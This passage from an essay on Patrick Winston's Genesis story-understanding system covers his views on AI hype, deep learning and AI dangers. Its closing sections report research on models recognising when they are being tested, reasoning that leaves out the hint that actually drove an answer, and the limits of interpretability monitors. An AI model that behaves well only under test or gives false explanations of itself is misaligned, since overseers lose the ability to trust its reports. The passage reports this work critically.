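A second demonstration concerned the 2007 cyberattack on Estonia, which came after the country moved a Soviet war memorial out of the centre of its capital. Many people suspected Russians, though nobody had proved it. When the story included the sentence "Estonia is my ally", Genesis found the pattern "aggression of a bully". When the group changed the ally to Russia, Genesis found "teaching a lesson". The programmers had written both patterns, so Genesis did not discover the two points of view, but the demonstration showed how one assumption about loyalty can reverse the interpretation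 of the same events.

The next example came from a meeting in Washington after the attacks of September 11, 2001, where a participant compared the Tet Offensive in Vietnam with the Arab-Israeli war of 1973. In both cases, the side that was attacked knew that its enemy was preparing for war. It also knew that the enemy would lose and that the enemy knew this, so it expected no attack. Winston's group wrote both stories as short lists of such statements and removed one statement from each. Genesis lined up the lists with the Needleman-Wunsch algorithm, which biologists use to compare protein and DNA sequences. The algorithm finds the best overall match between two sequences, leaving gaps where one has an item that the other lacks. Genesis then filled each gap from the other story, replacing the Viet Cong with the Egyptians and the Americans with the Israelis. For the missing end of the second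 story, it supplied "the Egyptians attack the Israelis".

Winston hoped that such tools would one day be as useful to political analysts as spreadsheets are to financial analysts. But his group had done the hardest part itself by choosing two comparable wars and describing them in nearly the same words. An analyst in 1973 would have had to pick Tet out of hundreds of possible precedents, some of which would have supported the opposite conclusion. The group took a step towards finding precedents by comparing about 15 conflicts, once by their keywords and once by the concept patterns they contained. The two methods produced different similarities, but that alone doesn't show which would help an analyst more.

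Genesis could also summarize a story by discarding every event without a causal link to another, and then everything that did not contribute to a central concept. With Pyrrhic victory as the concept, this cut "Macbeth" to about 20% of its original length. The summary kept the murder and Macduff's revenge but dropped the witches. It used the word "probably" where a cause came from an explanation rule.

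Winston's favorite demonstration used the story of Lu again. Someone asks Genesis whether Lu killed his fellow student because America is individualistic. At first, nothing in the graph connects American individualism to the killing. The copy that models a Chinese reader finds the belief that America is individualistic among its stored beliefs, adds it to the story and runs its rules again. This produces a chain from the belief to the killing, so the copy answers yes. The other copy has no such belief and answers no. Genesis records each of these steps in the inner language it uses for stories, so it can treat its own reasoning as another story.

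Winston said that Genesis was in some respects "self-aware", while admitting that the term can mean almost anything. Here it means that Genesis keeps a readable record of its reasoning and can use that record. This ability is much less than what most people mean by self-awareness, but it is useful and became part of Winston's answer to the dangers of AI.

### Mind's Eye

Genesis dealt with stories in words, but directed perception required a machine that could see. Winston worked on vision with Sajit Rao, who built a system that recognized activities such as approaching, jumping and giving, and could answer common-sense questions from Genesis. In 2011 they were taking part in Mind's Eye, a DARPA program to give unmanned systems visual intelligence. According to MIT News, the goal was a computer that could recognize and converse about 48 verbs.

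The verbs included "chase", "bury", "exchange" and "fly". Winston liked to point out that people can do only 47 of them. After a couple of years, DARPA reduced the list to 17. He recalled that by the end, anyone who could reliably recognize six would be a hero.

He explained the difficulty with two pictures, one of himself drinking and one of a cat drinking. The pictures look almost nothing alike, but people give both the same label because they see the same story, in which a thirsty creature gets liquid into its mouth. He used the example to argue for combining vision with stories, but Mind's Eye did not produce a system that proved him right. In 2018 Winston and Holmes were still working on adding perception to Genesis, so that a robot could tell the story of what it saw and did. Of the three hypotheses, directed perception still had the least working software to support it.

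### Objections and replies

Genesis's most obvious weakness was that it could not read real stories. Winston's group wrote or rewrote every text without metaphor, dialogue or complicated sentences so that START could parse it, and he was open about this. By 2018 the group had prepared about 1,000 stories, most of them only a few sentences long, and Winston and Holmes called the results "illustrations, not demonstrations". They expected other researchers to work out how to translate ordinary English into an inner language, and saw their own job as finding out what that language must contain. This division of labour is reasonable, but it meant that Genesis avoided much of what makes stories hard to understand. *Revisiting the Prepositional-Phrase Attachment Problem Using Explicit Commonsense Knowledge* (2021) called Genesis perhaps the most prominent story-understanding system, but added that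 all such systems could handle only "toy stories".

Critics also complained that people had written Genesis's knowledge for it, when the program should have learned it. By 2018 Genesis had about 100 common-sense rules and a few dozen concept patterns. Winston and Holmes replied that they were telling Genesis things in English, as a parent would tell a child, and that people learn much of what they know by being told. They also tried a larger source, ConceptNet, a database of common-sense statements from volunteers. It listed 43 causes of anger, including fishing, but lacked the rule that harming people angers them, presumably because that was too obvious for anyone to write down.

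Zhutian Yang, a student in the group, examined ConceptNet's roughly 100 entries on the verb "kill" and could turn about 50 of them into plausible rules. One rejected entry implied that someone who wants a nonviolent world may kill. Adding the 50 or so rules made no important difference to how Genesis read the test stories. Winston and Holmes took this as a sign that more rules would not add much to their model. But the group had written its original rules for those stories, so new ones could add little. A fairer test would have used stories that nobody had seen when writing the rules.

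The same problem weakens Winston's reply about the small number of tests. In 2012 he defended working with only two dozen stories, saying that he wanted to understand human understanding and that programs which process huge collections of text reveal little about it. Six years later he and Holmes compared Genesis to the Wright brothers' first aeroplane and said that statistical comparisons should wait until other systems had a similar range of abilities. An early prototype does not need to beat its rivals, but they also claimed that a small set of mechanisms was enough for a wide range of human abilities, and that claim needs testing on new cases. They reported that no new story had stopped them, but that a new story sometimes required a new capability.

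Winston also raised a doubt himself, asking his students what Genesis could know about love without hormones, or about dying without a body that rots. In 2015 he said he was "a little agnostic" about whether a machine could be intelligent without perception. He suspected that it would need some perception, though not much.

### What his students built

Much of Genesis came from student theses. Wolfgang Victor Hayden Yarlott, a member of the Crow Nation, reasoned that if stories are central to human intelligence, Genesis should be able to understand stories from any culture. He gave it five Crow stories, including one in which Old Man Coyote makes the world from mud in a way that nobody can understand. Genesis had no way to represent a cause that is certain but unknowable, so Yarlott added one. The group then noticed such causes in all sorts of other stories. He also wrote new concept patterns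 for creation, vision quests and successful tricksters. Genesis then made dozens of inferences, which he considered a solid step towards a system that works across cultures.

Other students used Genesis to compose stories, to track what each character knows, or to retell a story so that a chosen character looks good. One experiment imitated a symptom of schizophrenia, using a story in which a girl who can't reach a door handle fetches an umbrella. Most people infer that she wants to extend her reach, but some people with schizophrenia infer that she is going out in the rain. The group reproduced the second answer by swapping two lines of code, so that Genesis looked for the usual reason to fetch an umbrella before looking for an explanation in the story. This is an elegant idea about what might go wrong, but reproducing one symptom is weak evidence about its cause in people.

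Mark Finlayson addressed the complaint that people had to supply the concept patterns. In the 1920s the Russian scholar Vladimir Propp had worked out by hand the recurring plot elements of Russian folktales, such as an act of villainy or the hero's reward. Finlayson's 2012 doctoral thesis modelled how a program could extract such elements from the tales themselves, by merging stories and looking for what they share. His work also partly answered the objection about rewritten stories, because he used stories that people had written for people, though the software needed a great deal of human annotation to handle difficult passages.

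Genesis also gained a learning program called STUDENT, which builds a model of a concept from a short series of positive and negative examples, much as Winston's arch program had done. *Three Stage Narrative Analysis* (Khan, Ahsan and Hameed, 2025) cites STUDENT and Genesis as part of the motivation for its own analysis of film scripts, but its methods are quite different. It scores the emotional tone of words to trace how a film's mood rises and falls, and leaves the detection of concepts, the part closest to Genesis, for future work. Genesis seems to have had more influence as an example of what a program might look for in a story than as software that other researchers use.

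Winston kept working on Genesis until he died on July 19, 2019, at 76. In the spring of 2017 he was still teaching his course on human intelligence and demonstrating "Macbeth" to a visitor in his office. *The Genesis Enterprise*, dated December 15, 2018, describes several projects in progress. One was a problem solver that took its instructions as very short stories, including one on how to mix a martini, so that a person could teach a robot by telling it what to do. Another would have let Genesis learn by asking volunteers questions over the Internet.

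## What he said about hype, deep learning and the dangers of AI

In February 2011 IBM's question-answering system Watson beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Two months later, the organizers of a symposium for MIT's 150th anniversary had Winston on the program. They had asked him for a balanced review of fifty years of AI that wouldn't insult anyone, especially his senior colleagues. He told the audience that he had given up on this early that morning. The talk he gave instead, in InfiniteMIT's *Computation and the Transformation of Practically Everything*, contains much of what he thought about hype.

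He called Watson a tremendous engineering achievement, the work of thirty smart people over several years, but he agreed with the philosophers that it had limits. He said Watson couldn't attend a conference about itself, because it had no model of itself and couldn't discuss how it worked. That year he also told MIT News that Watson had answered "Richard Nixon" when a clue asked for a first lady, and he took such blunders as a sign that it lacked human-like intelligence. Human contestants make mistakes too, but a person who was guessing would at least have named a woman. He expected that even systems like his own "won't be as smart as people for a very, very long time".

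Winston had seen people draw the wrong lesson from an impressive program before. In 1961 James Slagle's program at MIT solved freshman calculus problems about as well as the best undergraduates, and researchers concluded that general intelligence was at most a couple of decades away. They had overlooked how much harder it is to give a program common sense than to make it an expert in a narrow subject. During the expert systems boom of the early 1980s, as he remembered it, people held vast conferences to sell the technology to each other. He concluded that a new business had better solve somebody's problem or give somebody a new toy.

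He mentioned neural networks only briefly, as an idea that "comes around every 30 years or so". Researchers had proposed them in the 1940s and revived them in the 1980s, so by his count the next revival was due in the late 2010s. It came in the autumn of 2012, when a deep network called AlexNet won the main image recognition contest by a wide margin, and neural networks have not fallen out of favor since. A few months before that contest, Winston had published a paper on the next 50 years of AI. According to the abstract in New Savanna's *Patrick Henry Winston, "The Next 50 years"* (2024), he predicted a genuine computational theory of human intelligence within that time, if researchers asked the right, biologically inspired questions.

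### Captions, school buses and Elon Musk

By August 2015, when Winston lectured at MIT on story understanding, deep learning was in the news every week. He liked many of the new products, and described Amazon's Echo speaker as "Siri in a beer can". But he was puzzled by the excitement over a program that captioned photographs. It had described one picture as "A group of young people playing a game of frisbee".

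Winston argued that the program had far less understanding than the caption suggested. It had learned from still photographs, so it had no knowledge of motion or play, or of what it means to be young. He suspected that it would write the same caption if someone replaced the young faces with old ones. He called this "parasitic semantics", meaning that readers supply the intelligence when they interpret the sentence, then credit the program with it. This is a good warning about judging a system by one fluent sentence, but he didn't report swapping the faces, which would have tested his suspicion directly.

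He also showed images that fool neural networks. In an example from a 2013 paper by Christian Szegedy and others, a network recognized a school bus in one picture but not in a copy that the researchers had changed too slightly for people to notice. A 2015 paper by Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune showed the opposite error, in which a network confidently found school buses in patterns that look nothing like a bus to people. Winston guessed that the patterns shared a texture with real buses. These examples are strong evidence that the networks relied on different features from the ones people use, but weaker evidence about what networks could learn from more data and better training.

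Winston then discussed Elon Musk's 2014 remark that with artificial intelligence "we are summoning the demon". He pointed out that Musk had made it off the cuff, in answer to a question at an anniversary of MIT's aeronautics department. "We can't stop ourselves from chuckling," Winston said of people who had worked in AI for decades. He said they found it curious because philosophers such as Hubert Dreyfus used to tell them that AI was "not possible", and now it was described as the scariest thing imaginable.

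The 1965 Dreyfus quotation on Winston's own slide is milder. It says that significant developments in AI "must await computers of an entirely different sort". Winston partly conceded the point, because the recent achievements had needed massive amounts of computing. The joke is also not an argument against Musk. He and Dreyfus were talking about machines half a century apart, and Dreyfus's mistake about what was possible is not evidence of whether Musk was wrong about the danger.

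Winston had no doubt that machines would think. In the same lecture he said that Watson had "a kind of intelligence", though not every kind, and that it was silly to argue about the word. He borrowed Minsky's term "suitcase word" for words like "intelligence", which are so big that people can stuff anything into them. This is consistent with his 2011 remarks, in which he denied only that Watson's intelligence was like ours. In *The Early History of Artificial Intelligence*, a recording that the online education company GetSmarter published in 2022, after his death, he said there was no reason to doubt that computers would think someday, and added, "That day is approaching."

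### The "lunatic fringe"

As deep learning spread, Winston began to joke about his own position. "I do screwball AI," he told a reporter from Nautilus in 2017. In December 2018 he told MIT Technology Review, "I belong to the lunatic fringe that still works on symbolic reasoning." But he was not hostile to the new methods. In April 2017 a former student showed him a drawing app with a neural network trained only on daisies. Winston sketched two flowers, the network turned them into daisies, and he said it was pretty cool.

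He made the serious case in his long report on Genesis, the same month as the "lunatic fringe" joke. Winston and Holmes were impressed by what deep networks could do with images, and they granted that human heads are full of neurons. But they resisted the idea that the best way to understand stories was to train a network with billions of parameters on an enormous number of examples. Following David Marr, they thought that researchers should work out the problem before choosing a mechanism. They also pointed out that engineers build complex systems in levels and can work at one level without knowing the details of the one below. For example, a programmer can sort a list without knowing how the chip adds numbers. If the brain works like this, a theory of story understanding does not need to mention neurons.

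Winston and Holmes also made the stronger claim that no neural network can have humanlike intelligence "without the equivalent of a symbolic abstraction layer". The word "equivalent" makes this hard to refute. If a network learned to understand stories, they could reply that it must have developed such a layer during training. To test the claim, someone would have to define in advance what counts as a symbolic layer and then look for it inside the network.

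Two months later, on February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a network with 1.5 billion parameters that could continue a story for several paragraphs, sometimes convincingly. Two weeks after that, and less than five months before his death, Winston spoke at "Hello World, Hello MIT", the celebration of the university's new college of computing. MIT's *Agenda* (2019) lists his talk as "Looking Back to Look Forward". He went through the history of AI at MIT, then said that the greatest computing innovation of all time was "us", because nothing else could think as people do. According to MIT News' *Addressing the promises and challenges of AI*, he ended by saying that he saw no reason why computers could not one day think like us and be "ethical and moral like we aspire to be".

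### What he proposed to do about the dangers

Winston's fullest answer on the dangers of AI is a short passage at the end of the 2015 lecture. He asked what we would want to do to protect ourselves if machines became really smart in the same ways that people are.

His main answer was that any system we depend on must be able to explain itself in our terms. It should tell him not just that something is a school bus, but why it thinks so. If it did something, it had better be able to defend itself "in something analogous to a court of law". He taught the same principle in his introductory course. Nono Martínez Alonso, who attended in 2016, recalled that he stressed the question "Can you explain why you think so?" In *Stories are the answer*, Martínez Alonso recalled Winston saying that if you don't know how a program reaches a conclusion, you can't trust it or debug it.

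Genesis could do a small version of this. In one of its stories, George shoots Alex, his wife's lover, after Alex brandishes a knife. Genesis identifies the shooting as self-defence. When asked what would happen if Alex didn't brandish a knife, Genesis removes that sentence, rereads the story, and reports "spiteful violence" instead of self-defence. The user can therefore check that the knife made the difference. The explanation is reliable because Genesis reaches its conclusions by following the same rules and links that it reports.

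Winston's second suggestion was to simulate intelligent machines for a long time, in as natural a world as possible, before turning them loose. After warning that he was becoming "a little bit on the whimsical side", he joked that perhaps we are the machines in such a simulation, and someone is checking whether we are dangerous. If so, he said, it isn't going very well.

Joke aside, the suggestion is sensible, and AI companies do test their models in artificial situations before release. Winston did not discuss the possibility that a machine able to tell a test from real use could behave well only during the test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from ordinary use. In pairs containing one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83%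 of the time, compared with 92% for people. A simulation would therefore have to be very realistic, and increasingly so as the models improved.

Winston's last point was that understanding our own intelligence is essential to the survival of the species. He wanted to make this his refrain, much as the Roman senator Cato the Elder is said to have ended every speech, whatever its subject, by demanding the destruction of Carthage. He didn't explain the claim, but his remarks to MIT News in 2011 suggest one reason, which is that much of the danger comes from people misunderstanding each other. He hoped that programs like Genesis would help people understand other cultures and see "through the fog of conflict and urgency".

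Winston also joined the AI World Society, which the Michael Dukakis Institute founded in November 2017 to develop norms for AI. He attended its first meeting at the Harvard Faculty Club on December 12 that year. Boston Global Forum's *Shaping Futures Magazine to Focus on Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity* lists him at a round table that day with Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, and Ian Goodfellow, one of the researchers behind the altered school bus. Winston became a member of the society's Standards and Practice Committee, according to the Michael Dukakis Institute's *Patrick Winston*. The committee's tasks included gathering information on threats from AI, auditing the decisions of those who build it, and working with the United Nations towards a treaty on AI modelled on the ban on chemical weapons.

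The society's principles strongly emphasize transparent reasoning that outsiders can audit, which is close to what Winston had asked for in 2015. But it is unclear whether he influenced them. In its tribute after his death, the institute calls him an active contributor from the first days but does not mention any position he took.

Winston left no detailed discussion of machines that pursue goals of their own, the danger that worries many AI safety researchers most. He did not explain how a machine might acquire a goal its designers never intended, or what to do if it resisted correction. His courtroom standard also assumes that the witness is honest, but a deceptive machine could give a clear and persuasive explanation that was false.

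### The man, the cat and today's models

Some of what Winston said about neural networks is now easy to check, including a claim about two pictures, one of him drinking and one of a cat drinking. In the 2011 talk he included a third, of himself raising a glass in a toast. It looks more like the first picture than the cat does, yet people label it differently. In 2015 he said that a deep network trained on pictures of him would never recognize that the cat was drinking.

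Today's leading models accept pictures as well as text, and they can readily say that both the man and the cat are drinking. In 2021, Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI introduced one method that made this possible. They trained a network called CLIP to match 400 million images with their accompanying text. Captions use the word "drinking" for people and cats alike, so the training teaches the network to associate pictures that have little else in common. Winston's claim may still be literally true, because a network that had seen only photographs of him might well fail on the cat. But he used the example to argue that the shared label depends on a story about thirst, and a network can learn the label from captions without anyone giving it such a story.

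Understanding stories was the harder test. Winston told The Boston Globe that this ability sets humans apart, adding, "And machines don't have it yet," MIT News reported. Any leading model can now explain why Macduff kills Macbeth, using Shakespeare's text instead of a simplified summary. But "Macbeth" is a poor test because the training data contain many essays about it.

Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, used less famous material. They gave six models five standard tests, most of which describe a situation and ask what someone is likely to feel or how best to respond. The models averaged 81%, against 56% for people in earlier studies. That is a large gap, but the tests were multiple choice and the situations were only a few sentences long.

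For longer stories, *Reading Subtext* (Subbiah et al., 2024) ruled out memorized answers by using short stories that had never appeared online, supplied by writers who then judged the models' summaries. All three models made factual errors in more than half of their summaries and struggled with subtext, although their best work included thoughtful analysis of themes. Those models are now several generations old, so their error rates are weak evidence about current ones. Machines now understand stories by the standard Winston applied to Genesis, which was to infer what the text leaves out and to name themes it never mentions.

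Winston's worry about explanation has held up best. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment much like the question about the knife. The researchers asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint, which had probably caused the switch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. In most cases, the models gave a plausible argument that left out the actual reason.

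*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) reports a simpler case, found by examining a model's internal workings. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one set of internal pathways estimated the size of the answer while another computed its last digit, 5. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, its output described the school method of adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1. The model had learned to do arithmetic and to explain arithmetic separately. People also give sincere but mistaken reasons for what they do, so a machine that explained itself as humans do would still not meet Winston's standard.

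Researchers are trying to get around this by reading a model's internal activity. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reported mixed progress in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). Lindsey's team has found it difficult to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms, so it is turning to safety work that can produce results within 18 months. Translating internal activity into text is going better, and Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools in production. But the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Reading internal activity is closer to what Winston wanted than a model's own account of itself, but people are now relying on systems that could not yet pass his test.

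### Was he wrong about deep learning?

Winston's view has done badly as an engineering forecast. In 2018 he and Holmes expected tomorrow's AI to come from discoveries about human intelligence as important as those of Copernicus and Darwin. It came mostly from larger networks, more data and more computing, the approach they had resisted. The blog New Savanna describes his dismissal of neural networks as reasonable until 2012, and adds that they could not deal with narrative until GPT-2 or GPT-3. That is generous to Winston on the timing, since GPT-2 appeared only in the last months of his life. But he had argued that networks were the wrong approach, as well as doubting that they could do it soon.

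Winston's defenders can answer that he wanted to know how people understand stories, and that building a machine that understands them in some other way does not answer that question. The difference in the amount of training alone suggests that people and language models use different methods. Warstadt and colleagues, who organized a 2023 competition to train language models on small amounts of text, estimated that a child encounters fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Children understand fairy tales long before that age. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. That is more than 100,000 times as much language as the child encounters.

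This defence works for the science, but it doesn't cover everything Winston said, because he did not keep the scientific question separate from the engineering one. In the 2015 lecture he asked whether engineers should care how human intelligence works and answered, "Absolutely." He said the Wright brothers had studied birds because birds could teach them about aerodynamics. So far the builders of large language models have needed much less from the study of people than he expected. He separately predicted a computational theory of human intelligence, and his schedule for that runs until 2062.
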